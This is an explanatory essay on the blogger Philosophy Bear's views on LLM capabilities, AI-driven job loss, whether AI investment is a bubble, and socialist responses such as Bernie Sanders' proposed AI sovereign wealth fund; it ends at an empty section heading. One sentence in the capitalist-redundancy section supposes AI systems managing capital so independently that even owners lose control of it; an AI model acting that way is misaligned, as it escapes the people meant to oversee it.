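# Philosophy Bear on AI, job loss and a socialist politics of automation

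## Who is Philosophy Bear, and why do they think AI can do white-collar work?

Philosophy Bear is the pen name of a left-wing blogger in Australia who writes about philosophy, politics and artificial intelligence. Their blog of the same name is on the newsletter platform Substack. Between September and November 2025, they posted about fare evasion by the poor, speech as a form of violence, economic theory and the advice forum "Am I the Asshole", and published two pieces on AI and the economy. In a Q&A with readers, Philosophy Bear said they were a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and that most questions about what is good depend on the welfare of sentient beings. They define welfare broadly, to include many kinds of good besides pleasure and satisfied desire.

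The blog has readers in two overlapping communities that took an early interest in the risks of advanced AI. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money and time, and rationalists gather on sites such as LessWrong. Philosophy Bear reposts essays on LessWrong but told readers in a thread there that they were "not a joiner", and they support effective altruism's work on AI from outside. They also like to defend positions that few others do. In a passage that the blog Velcro City reprinted in *thoughts on bear life*, they wrote that arguing for unusual opinions helps society get important questions right, even when the person arguing is probably wrong. The Velcro City blogger recommended the site but found Philosophy Bear credulous about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

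Philosophy Bear's argument about automation starts with the large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to predict text and then receives further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known LLM product. LLMs are most relevant to cognitive labour, which is paid work done mainly by reading, reasoning, writing or deciding, and includes most white-collar jobs. Labour displacement is the loss of jobs or working hours to machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

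The political side of the case concerns capital, meaning productive property such as factories, data centres and software, and the wealth that people invest in it. Capitalists make their living by owning capital, and they direct its use or pay others to do so. Workers have bargaining power, the ability to win better terms, when they can withhold labour that capitalists need. Left-wing responses to displacement include redistribution, which moves income or wealth between people through taxes, benefits or transfers, and public ownership, in which the state or a public fund owns all or part of firms or assets. AI governance means the laws, institutions and agreements that regulate how people build and use AI.

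Philosophy Bear is tentative about which jobs are safest. When a reader of the thread asked what skills to learn, Philosophy Bear said that people who work with their hands are "maybe in a more secure position than white-collar workers". They added that AI could even raise demand for manual computer technicians, and that the political, technical and economic uncertainties were huge.

### "Autocomplete on steroids"

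Philosophy Bear explained why they take LLMs seriously in an essay called *You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it*, which they wrote after hearing a remark on a left-wing podcast. The essay probably dates from early 2024, because the Velcro City blogger's reply, *bear discovers fire*, mentions the discovery of chatbot text in peer-reviewed journals, a scandal of that spring. In the reply, the blogger quotes and answers four objections that Philosophy Bear raised to the phrase "autocomplete on steroids", which likens an LLM to the phone feature that suggests the next word.

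Philosophy Bear objected that the phrase misdescribes a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. People then compare or rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. The finished system still produces one token at a time, but it no longer estimates what would come next on the internet. The Velcro City blogger supposed that ordinary autocomplete also learns from feedback, but conceded the point for lack of expertise. The blogger was right to concede, because a phone keyboard learns a user's habits only to better predict what that user will type.

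The phrase also obscures, in Philosophy Bear's view, the discovery behind the current generation of LLMs: with little extra setup, a system that predicts the next word can answer difficult questions and write what a user asks for. The Velcro City blogger accepts this but asks what it is good for. They had been challenging AI enthusiasts on LinkedIn to name one job that the technology would replace, and nobody had answered. The challenge is fair, because a job takes more than skill at answering questions. It combines many tasks with clients, deadlines and responsibility for mistakes. But the lack of replies on LinkedIn is weak evidence about the labour market, and asking for a whole job demands too much. If four people with AI can do the work of five, an employer can displace a worker without automating anyone's entire job.

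The two bloggers disagree most deeply about what goes on inside the model. Philosophy Bear thinks the word "autocomplete" makes people falsely confident that they know what that is. They argue that, past a certain point, a system can predict text only if it has some working model of the world the text describes. They had already made this argument in a 2019 essay, later reissued as *Recent advances in natural language processing* (2022). In their view, language works because relations between words mirror relations between things, so a good enough statistical model of the words is implicitly a model of the things. This step relies on a general rule that if X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. Here X is the LLM, Y is the body of text and Z is the world. In *ChatGPT understands language*, they restated the rule and added the condition that both models be faithful enough.

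Their clearest illustration is chess. The blogger Scott Alexander had reported on an experiment that trained GPT-2, an early LLM, on games written in chess notation. The model had no picture of a board, but the rules of chess determine which strings of notation can follow which, so a system that learns the patterns in the strings learns something about the game. Philosophy Bear admits that ordinary language fits the world more loosely than notation fits chess, since people speak vaguely and say false things. They also ask readers to imagine a program that learns to predict the next frame of a film from patches of colour. Most people would accept that this program had formed some notion of chairs and trees, and Philosophy Bear sees no reason to treat words differently, since a patch of colour has no more meaning in itself than a word does.

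The Velcro City blogger claims no knowledge of the inside of an LLM and doubts that Philosophy Bear has any. The blogger argues that an LLM models "language-as-used" at most, and that language is a poor map of the world, contested and always changing. This reply addresses the argument by challenging its condition that both models be faithful enough, since whoever copies a bad map copies its errors. A commenter on *ChatGPT understands language* gave the example of assembly instructions for a simple object, which can be baffling as prose but obvious as a diagram, which is why engineers make technical drawings.

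Another commenter on the same essay, however, distinguished the claim that an LLM has an inaccurate model of the world, which is certainly true, from the claim that it has no model at all. The commenter cited an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal Othello moves, and argued that it had developed a model of the board. The Velcro City objection supports only the claim of inaccuracy, and employers can tolerate more inaccuracy in some jobs than in others.

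The argument about jobs also does not depend on whether LLMs "understand" anything. In the 2019 essay, Philosophy Bear discusses the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. They reply that it is about understanding itself, not the capacity to handle tasks, and may have no practical consequence for what AI can do. An employer who wants the questions answered may be satisfied with a system that does not understand them.

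Philosophy Bear's remaining objection is that the label will comfort nobody once LLMs have replaced "everyone whose job can be done by receiving text and responding with text". Here *bear discovers fire* borrows the technology writer Cory Doctorow's point that bosses may replace workers with AI that cannot do the job. This challenges Philosophy Bear's view of what AI can do, but it is no more comforting to a dismissed worker. The Velcro City blogger then changes the subject to philosophers' job worries and the bad incentives in universities.

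Philosophy Bear had also pointed to rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, and asked, "What numbers must I show you to make you take this seriously?" The Velcro City blogger replies that growth that will eventually flatten looks exponential to anyone in the middle of it. The blogger also compares benchmarks to IQ tests, which measure how good people are at IQ tests, and adds that AI companies set the questions and mark the answers. Both are legitimate objections to predicting job losses from a chart. The blogger doesn't say when or at what level progress should stop, so only later results could test the first objection. Answering the second requires a test based on work that somebody pays for.

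The rest of the Velcro City blogger's reply is about tactics. The blogger says "autocomplete on steroids" may be inaccurate, but the everyday metaphor can rouse non-experts and already seems to be doing so. The blogger argues that Philosophy Bear adds to the hype by writing about how powerful the technology is and illustrating posts with AI images, and that the more people use these systems, the more convinced of their power they become. A commenter named Mark answered that if people who look closely at something are consistently impressed, it may be impressive.

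Whether a slogan recruits people doesn't affect whether it is true, so the tactical points don't answer the four objections. They are relevant to the essay's title, though, which is also a claim about tactics. The Velcro City blogger even shares some of Philosophy Bear's impatience, calling the constant listing of chatbot errors tedious and probably self-defeating.

### Performance on paid work

Researchers have since built tests that come closer to meeting the Velcro City objections. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*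 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress was about to flatten in 2024. It also partly answers the LinkedIn challenge, because each success is work that a professional was once paid to do. But the best model still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects also have a set brief and deliverable, whereas many salaried people spend part of their time working out what needs doing.

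In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This supports the suspicion that benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness at work. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble identifying the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

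These results are compatible. The Remote Labor Index counts finished products that are as good as a professional's, while Epoch asked whether the work would satisfy one demanding employer. A model can earn most of the marks on every task without ever reaching that standard. Together, the results support Philosophy Bear's central point that a system trained to predict text can do a good deal of paid cognitive labour. They give much less support to the idea that it can already take over a researcher's whole job, since the weaknesses Epoch found are in judgement.

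### The dispute on the left in 2026

The same quarrel spread across the American left early in 2026, when *The left is missing out on AI*, by Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer, accused the movement of refusing to engage with AI. Kagan-Kans quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* describing LLMs as machines that merely predict or rearrange text. He attributes much of this to the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. No improvement in LLMs could count against a claim made in principle, so Kagan-Kans treats it as a philosophical definition that others later mistake for a finding about capabilities.

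Two of the arguments in Transformer match Philosophy Bear's: that training on human preferences has changed what the models do, and that prediction on a large enough scale probably forces a system to represent the world. Kagan-Kans also compares dismissing AI as next-token prediction to climate denial. Carbon dioxide absorbs enough infrared radiation to matter, though its 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds too small. Similarly, "It just predicts the next token" describes a mechanism, but people take it as proof that the effects must be small. Kagan-Kans argues that if the left expects the bubble to burst by itself, it will see no need to regulate AI or prepare for it. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that improvement would stall, a few weeks before three markedly stronger models came out.

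Gita Jackson replied within days in *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, published in Aftermath. Jackson says that simple mathematics is still simple when done billions of times, and that a machine that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" cannot reason. Both arguments are weak. Simple steps can add up to a complicated process, as they do in a brain, and miscounting letters is a poor guide to how many freelance projects the same system can finish.

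Jackson's political argument is stronger. Jackson writes that leftists like high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they ask who benefits from any technology. Companies such as Uber and Lyft promised less work but left people working more. Jackson describes the Luddites as skilled workers who saw how others could use machines to exploit them. This argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a machine that does a job well gives its owner more power over workers than one that does it badly. Philosophy Bear could therefore accept Jackson's politics and keep their own view of the technology.

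Catherine Bracy, writing from within the movement, mostly sided with Transformer in *The Critics are Right*. Bracy works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups pressing for AI rules in California, so the charge that the left is absent isn't true of everyone. Bracy argues that whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter" politically, because AI is already reshaping society, and that nobody can build a popular campaign around a technology after conceding that it is unimportant. Coming from an organiser, this counts as evidence against the Velcro City theory that belittling AI mobilises people. Bracy credits the left's gains in public opinion largely to the AI industry's bad behaviour.

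Socialist magazines were still divided over AI in the autumn. In October, Villarreal (2026) wrote in *Marxism in the Age of AI* that scepticism had "warped many otherwise hardnosed perspectives" on the left and that current methods are on track for AGI. He agreed that AI investment is a bubble. Two weeks later, Lee (2026) urged writers and organisers in *Socialists and AI* to refuse AI, partly because it "can only spit out what it has been fed". A system with that limit would be of little use to a client with a new brief, but Anthropic published the 41.3% score four days after Lee's article. Lee's other reason, that writing and organising are creative and social work, does not depend on what LLMs can do.

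## Why expect job loss whether or not AI is a bubble?

In the title of a brief comment on 24 October 2025, Philosophy Bear wrote that it was hard to see how AI "doesn't lead to job loss one way or another". The subtitle was "Either the massive investment in AI is a bubble, or it is not." The natural reading is that people lose jobs in both cases. If the investment is a bubble, investors have paid far more than AI will earn, and people will lose their jobs in the recession that follows when the bubble bursts. If it isn't a bubble, AI has to earn back an enormous sum, and much of that money will come from employers who buy AI instead of paying people.

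Readers need to accept less to agree with this argument than with the essay on pretending to be unimpressed. Someone who thinks LLMs are nearly useless should expect a crash, and therefore job losses. For example, LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, a left-wing critique, calls fears of mass replacement dubious but warns of a "high risk of an AI-driven crisis".

Financiers were divided at the time over whether AI stocks were in a bubble. Eight days before the comment, Thornhill (2025) reported in *AI's double bubble trouble* that the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks were warning about share prices. The forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble* cites a Bank of America survey from that month in which 54% of fund managers thought AI stocks were in a bubble and 38% did not.

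### If the bubble bursts

In *AI briefing*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, Bivens describes two ways AI investment supports the American economy. Shareholders spend more when share prices rise, and companies spend heavily on buildings, equipment and software. A crash would reverse both. Six days after Philosophy Bear's comment, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) wrote in *Yes: AI Is a Bubble* that the economy would probably be in recession without the optimism about AI. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also said that a reversal of the investment would risk a recession, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*.

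A fall in share prices would cut spending by less than the wealth lost, because people spend only part of their paper gains. AI investment is easier to measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, puts American spending on AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. If all the extra spending vanished, the direct fall in American GDP would be less than 2.1%, because many of the chips are imports and foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss.

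The closest precedent is the dot-com crash that began in 2000. The Nasdaq share index fell by 76%, and roughly 300,000 tech workers lost their jobs in the next two years, according to Duke University's *Caution and Opportunity*. Those workers made up only about 0.25% of American employees. A bubble can also deflate slowly, with share prices standing still while profits catch up, and governments and central banks can soften a crash. A burst bubble would therefore almost certainly eliminate some jobs, starting with data-centre construction and the AI companies themselves, but it would not necessarily cause a deep recession.

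### If the investment pays off

Some purely illustrative numbers show why a successful investment could also cost jobs. Suppose companies spend $500 billion in a year on chips and data centres. They need to earn 30% a year on it, because chips go out of date quickly and investors want a profit as well. That means earning:

$500 billion × 30% = $150 billion a year

Suppose too that all of this comes from employers who use AI to cut their wage bills. They won't buy AI that costs as much as it saves. If they pay half of their savings to the AI companies, they must save:

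$150 billion ÷ 50% = $300 billion a year

At $100,000 a job, this comes to three million jobs, or about 2% of American payroll employment.

Actual spending is higher. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will put more than $1 trillion into AI in 2026. On the same assumptions, that would require savings equal to six million jobs at $100,000 each, spread over many countries. Another year of spending would require a further return.

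The weakest assumption is that all the money comes from wages. If only a third of it did, the estimate would fall from three million jobs to one million. The rest could come from new products, such as a drug nobody would otherwise have discovered or a subscription people buy for their own use. It could also come from other companies' profits. For example, an advertiser who moves a budget from a search engine to a chatbot adds to AI revenue without dismissing anyone. In *Pop It Now*, Wilkins reports the economist Dean Baker's argument that AI companies can justify their share prices only if AI brings in huge revenues or if profits at other American corporations collapse.

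AI can also pay for itself by helping each worker produce more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Amodei has since invoked the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises when it becomes cheaper. If AI does 90% of a job, everyone can work on the remaining 10%. Employment will fall, though, unless customers want about ten times as much of the product. They might want far more software or legal advice, but a company doesn't need ten times as many payroll runs.

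Jobs lost in one place can also reappear elsewhere. Employers who save on wages may cut prices or pay larger dividends, and whoever receives the money can spend it on other things. An estimate of displaced workers is therefore not a forecast of unemployment. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. In June he put this at 15 million people over a decade and described them as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. That leaves open how long they would wait and how much the new positions would pay.

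Much larger job losses could undermine the profits that pay for automation. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) published an argument that putting 50% or 80% of people out of work would cause a depression deeper than the 1930s one, because companies cannot profit from products that nobody can afford. Governments would probably act well before then. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) raised this objection to a widely read story about AI unemployment, and also doubted that companies could cut staff so fast.

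### If both happen

Investors can overpay for a technology that works. The dot-com crash left behind fibre-optic networks that made internet access cheap, and the internet later changed most office jobs. In *Revisiting the AI Bubble*, Miessler expects both a massive crash and a terrible time for knowledge workers, and complains that people choose one story and "make it their religion".

This possibility strengthens Philosophy Bear's case, because a crash could speed up the replacement of workers. Briggs found in decades of data that companies tend to automate when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady in good times, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five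 years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Workers who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession can hope that employers will hire again in the recovery, but a job that a company automates during the recession may not return.

### Replacement by AI that can't do the job

Cory Doctorow's argument, which *bear discovers fire* used against Philosophy Bear, adds a third route to job loss. In *The real economic AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), on his site Craphound, Doctorow blames the AI salesman, who "can 100% convince your boss to fire you" whatever the product can do. People can lose their jobs this way before any bubble bursts. Some of these losses should reverse, since a company that dismisses people it needs will have to rehire or lose customers. But if its competitors have made the same mistake, customers may have to put up with worse service.

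Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April 2026 that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work.

Managers can also err in the other direction. The political writer Richard Hanania listed eight reasons a manager might keep employees whose reports AI could write, including the pleasure of bossing people around and having someone to share the blame. These motives would slow displacement even if AI worked perfectly. Layoffs are therefore a poor measure of what AI can do, as deBoer argues in *Layoffs Cannot Prove the Efficacy of AI*.

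### The American labour market in late 2026

Businesses are adopting AI steadily but unevenly. A Census Bureau survey found that 25% of American workplaces use it, including more than 60% of workplaces in computing and publishing. More than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to use it within six months, but adoption growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten, as Lichtenberg reports.

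Gross job losses are the jobs employers cut, without subtracting the jobs they or others create. Challenger's firm counts the cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. They blamed it for 142,393 cuts from January to November, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). The November cuts also came from a wider range of companies. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger says that consumer-goods makers and insurers are now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans for how they work. Still, announced cuts for all reasons from January to November were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025.

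The AI total averages about 13,000 a month, while American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September. Announcements can overstate or understate AI's effect, because an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count leaves out hiring freezes and workers who leave and aren't replaced.

Those omissions matter because the weakness in 2026 has been in hiring. Employers made 5.4 million hires in September, a rate of 3.4%, while the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record in early November. Young people looking for a first job suffer most when hiring slows. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Goldman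 found that people who lose AI-exposed jobs need about five extra weeks to find work, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

Goldman's model put the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in the rest of construction. Lichtenberg warns against comparing this with Goldman's count of 208,000 AI layoffs since May 2023, because the first is an estimate of growth above a trend and the second is a count of announcements. The construction jobs also end once the data centres are built, and they depend on investment that may be a bubble. If the bubble bursts, they would disappear just when other workers needed them.

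Total employment has stalled, but AI is only one possible cause. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month. It had shrunk by a million over the year. One economist Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job have one. Either a shortage of workers or a shortage of jobs can hold payrolls flat, but wages usually rise faster when workers are scarce. Wages rose by only 3% over the year, less than inflation.

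These figures show that AI has hurt particular groups of workers. They don't yet test the dilemma, because AI investment has neither collapsed nor earned its return. Goldman expects layoffs to stay low for another year and AI displacement to have a larger effect after that.

### Advice to a worried reader

Philosophy Bear guessed that manual workers may be safer, so they gave the reader who had asked about skills the "very tentative advice" to lean towards jobs with a manual component, all else being equal. They told the reader to take any prediction about the safest work "with a grain of salt". They also said that experience in an industry that later disappears is better than no experience, and that tens of millions of people would face the same problems.

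This reverses an older expectation that a degree would protect workers, which seemed reasonable when looms, tractors and factory robots had mostly replaced physical work. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers were less likely to take over occupations that paid well and required more education. LLMs changed this because developers could train them on an enormous supply of writing, and much office work is done entirely on a computer. There is no comparable record of plumbers' movements, and a robot plumber would also need good hands and the ability to work in unfamiliar kitchens. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like a one-year-old.

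The American figures fit the advice so far. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs, while specialist building contractors added 8,800 jobs in November. But manual skill protects a worker much better against replacement by an LLM than against a recession. Past downturns hurt routine workers, including machine operators, and builders lose work when investment stops. If many office workers retrain as electricians, they will compete for the same work and hold down pay. An electrician who can wire houses and hospitals is safer than one who has only worked on data centres.

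## Who gains from automation, and what should the left do?

Retraining can protect an individual worker, but it doesn't change who receives the income when machines take over the work. On 8 November 2025, Philosophy Bear published *Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore*, an essay about the owners of those machines. In the subtitle they wrote that many people have wondered about the redundancy of labourers but "few have thought about the coming redundancy of capitalists".

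This argument is a reconstruction from the title and subtitle. Capitalists have the job of directing how capital is used, and they also have a legal claim to the income from it. Choosing investments and running companies are cognitive labour, so AI that can replace analysts and lawyers can eventually replace investors and chief executives too. Capital would then produce just as much without capitalists' help. They would still own it, but would need a strategy for protecting income they no longer did anything to earn.

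An owner whose work is taken over by AI can keep most of their income, while an employee whom AI replaces loses a whole salary. Suppose someone owns a company, runs it alone and takes home $900,000 a year. A hired manager would cost $200,000, so the other $700,000 comes from ownership. If AI can run the company for $10,000, the owner can stop working and still collect $890,000.

Owners who no longer run their company keep their legal right to its profits. An heir who has never visited the family factory still receives them. Large companies separated ownership from management long ago. Karl Marx observed in the third volume of *Capital* that joint-stock companies already paid managers to do the capitalist's work, and in 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how shareholders in big American corporations had lost control to executives but still collected dividends.

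Redundancy does more damage to the moral case for profit, which people often defend as a reward for good judgement. That defence fails if a machine makes the judgements. Profit can still be defended on the grounds that investors give up spending and risk losing their money, and some philosophers hold that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly, whether or not they are useful. A consequentialist like Philosophy Bear would accept private ownership only as far as it has good results, such as encouraging people to save.

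Owners might also become easier to replace politically. A government that takes over a company today risks losing the people who know how to run it. If anyone could hire equally good AI managers, the government would lose much less. Owners who expected this could buy political influence, keep the best AI for themselves, or share enough of the gains that few voters would want to expropriate them. The title also allows a more alarming reading, in which AI systems manage capital so independently that the owners lose control of it too.

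### Workers' bargaining power

In December 2024 the blogger L Rudolf L argued that AI able to replace human labour would entrench existing wealth and power. Talent is currently hard to buy, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often more interested in a mission than a salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money, but SpaceX is well ahead. Anyone who could pay for the computers could run copies of an equally talented AI system. Rich people could then turn money directly into results, and people without money would lose their main way of overtaking the rich.

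Workers would lose bargaining power for the same reason. If a strike would have cost a company $1 million a day but AI can keep 80% of the work going, the strike costs only $200,000 a day, and the company can hold out five times as long for the same loss. L Rudolf L extends this argument to governments. Modern states have needed educated, healthy and fairly contented workers to compete with other states, which gave rulers a selfish reason to look after people. Rulers would lose that reason if AI ran their economies and armies.

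A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could prevent poverty in this world. But people living on it would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid it. L Rudolf L doubts that voters would then equalize wealth, citing the historian Walter Scheidel's argument that large falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. The best outcome L Rudolf L expects by default is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and with hardly any social mobility.

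L Rudolf L agrees with the reconstructed argument that the capitalist's job can disappear. An investment fund might launch hundreds of companies run by AI, with no human founders. But L Rudolf L thinks this would strengthen investors, because they would no longer need to bargain with talented people. The Philosophy Bear title raises the possibility that it would also make investors dispensable.

Which effect is larger depends partly on timing. Owners rely on courts, police and voters to uphold their ownership. If AI can manage companies while employers still need many workers, a labour movement could demand a share of ownership and threaten to strike for it. If owners first acquire AI that replaces both workers and police, it won't matter that the owners are no longer needed as managers. L Rudolf L therefore wants people to secure protections while they still have leverage, and regards democracy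 as their best asset.

### What Philosophy Bear favours

In a Q&A thread that probably dates from early 2025, Philosophy Bear gives a political direction but no programme of taxes, benefits or public ownership. One reader recalled Philosophy Bear's support for "post capitalist" economic structures and asked whether an extreme acceleration of capitalism could bring them about. Philosophy Bear replied that faster technological growth was wise, apart from their concerns about AGI and some biotechnology, but that it differed from accelerating capitalism, although people "often (wrongly)" equate the two.

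Government policy can speed up technology or capitalism separately. A government that pays for medical research and gives away the results speeds up technology without giving private owners a larger role, while one that weakens unions speeds up capitalism and may not produce any new technology. Philosophy Bear favours technology in general but is wary of AGI. This exception matters a great deal because their economic argument is about AGI, which would make most cognitive labour unnecessary.

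Philosophy Bear's interest in ownership also appears in the title of a 29 September 2025 post, *Marginalism, equity and equity*, which they introduced as a response to an argument by Matt Bruenig. Marginalism is the economic approach that explains wages and profits by what one more worker or machine would add to output. "Equity" can mean fairness or shares in a company. Bruenig, who founded the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, has long advocated a social wealth fund, through which the state would own shares and pay every citizen an equal dividend. Philosophy Bear's reply to him doesn't by itself imply support for that plan.

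Philosophy Bear is more definite about allies. They told a reader that effective altruism's direct effects had been "remarkably good" and that they supported its work on animal welfare and disease as well as AI. They find the wider technology subculture "quite scary" and gave the investor Peter Thiel as an example. In their view, effective altruism offers a broad humanitarianism to people who don't fit into the existing left and who would be no better without the movement. They were much more interested in how to reach effective altruists than in whether the movement was left-wing.

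Philosophy Bear also advised a physics student who wanted to work on AI safety. They suggested contacting many possible supervisors and looking for one who would commit in advance to a project on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

The strategy is attractive because effective altruists already believe that AI could be very powerful, so socialists don't have to convince them of that first. But someone can want AI to be safe without wanting the public to own it. If five billionaires owned an AGI that did exactly what they asked, its developers would have solved alignment in the narrow sense, but everyone else would still have no bargaining power. The left would have to persuade its new allies that concentrated ownership is itself a danger.

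The left would also have to use the technology. Bruenig told Transformer he was worried that the left might refuse AI tools in politics while the right adopted them. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 44% of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic consultants.

### A public share of AI companies

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much more concrete plan on 18 June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax "systemically important AI activity". Each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales would make a one-time payment in shares that gives the federal government half the company. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), a company with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI so that the tax fell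 only on the AI part. The bill also has rules to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax.

The idea came from two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that governments don't have to collect taxes in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. AI companies would pay by issuing new shares. For the public to own half of a company with 100 million shares, the company would have to issue another 100 million, which would halve each existing shareholder's stake.

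Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and to pay about $1,000 a year to every American, Fortune (2026) reports. The bill would allow the government to spend 5% of the shares' average market value each year. With about 340 million Americans, that gives:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 340 million = about $1,030 each

The payments would therefore use nearly the whole allowance, leaving little for the housing, education and health care that Sanders also wants the fund to support. Because the public would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, more than the roughly $630 billion in dividends that all S&P 500 companies together paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable.

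Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could also raise money by regularly selling shares without reducing its influence, but Roll Call reports that the bill forbids sales. The ban makes sense if the aim is control, since a fund with exactly half the votes would lose that half by selling any shares. But it also means the fund couldn't sell to limit the public's losses if AI is a bubble. The bill would prohibit the government from using the fund to bail the companies out.

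Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the payments to give workers more bargaining power, because people with some financial security can refuse a bad job. At $1,000 a year, or $19 a week, the effect would be tiny. Any real power in the plan comes from the votes attached to the shares.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast those votes. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. In *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨 (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government would have equal representation on each company's board and could veto decisions that harm the public. Sanders told reporters that board members could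 oppose decisions likely to cause widespread job loss.

Once employers no longer needed labour, ordinary Americans would have power over AI through elections instead of strikes. This answers L Rudolf L's worry, but only if elections hold the government to account. Fortune notes that 67 countries have sovereign wealth funds, including Norway, China and the United Arab Emirates. Those three have very different governments, so a public fund evidently doesn't make a state answer to its people. A president with a friendly Senate could also fill the commission with people who would never use its veto. The plan does nothing for workers in other countries. An Australian who lost a job to American AI would get no payment and have no vote on the commission.

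The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but parts of the idea have support beyond the left. Roll Call reports that President Trump has talked about the public becoming a partner in AI companies. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that large, permanent job losses would probably require long-term income support, which taxes on AI companies or capital gains could fund.

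These proposals would redistribute income without giving the public a comparable say. Sanders wants people to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman later indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary scheme. Bearer-Friend and Polcz predict that such a scheme would produce shares without votes, or contracts that a later administration could cancel. Giving away some income to keep control would be a promising strategy for redundant capitalists.

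### Sharing AI and slowing it down

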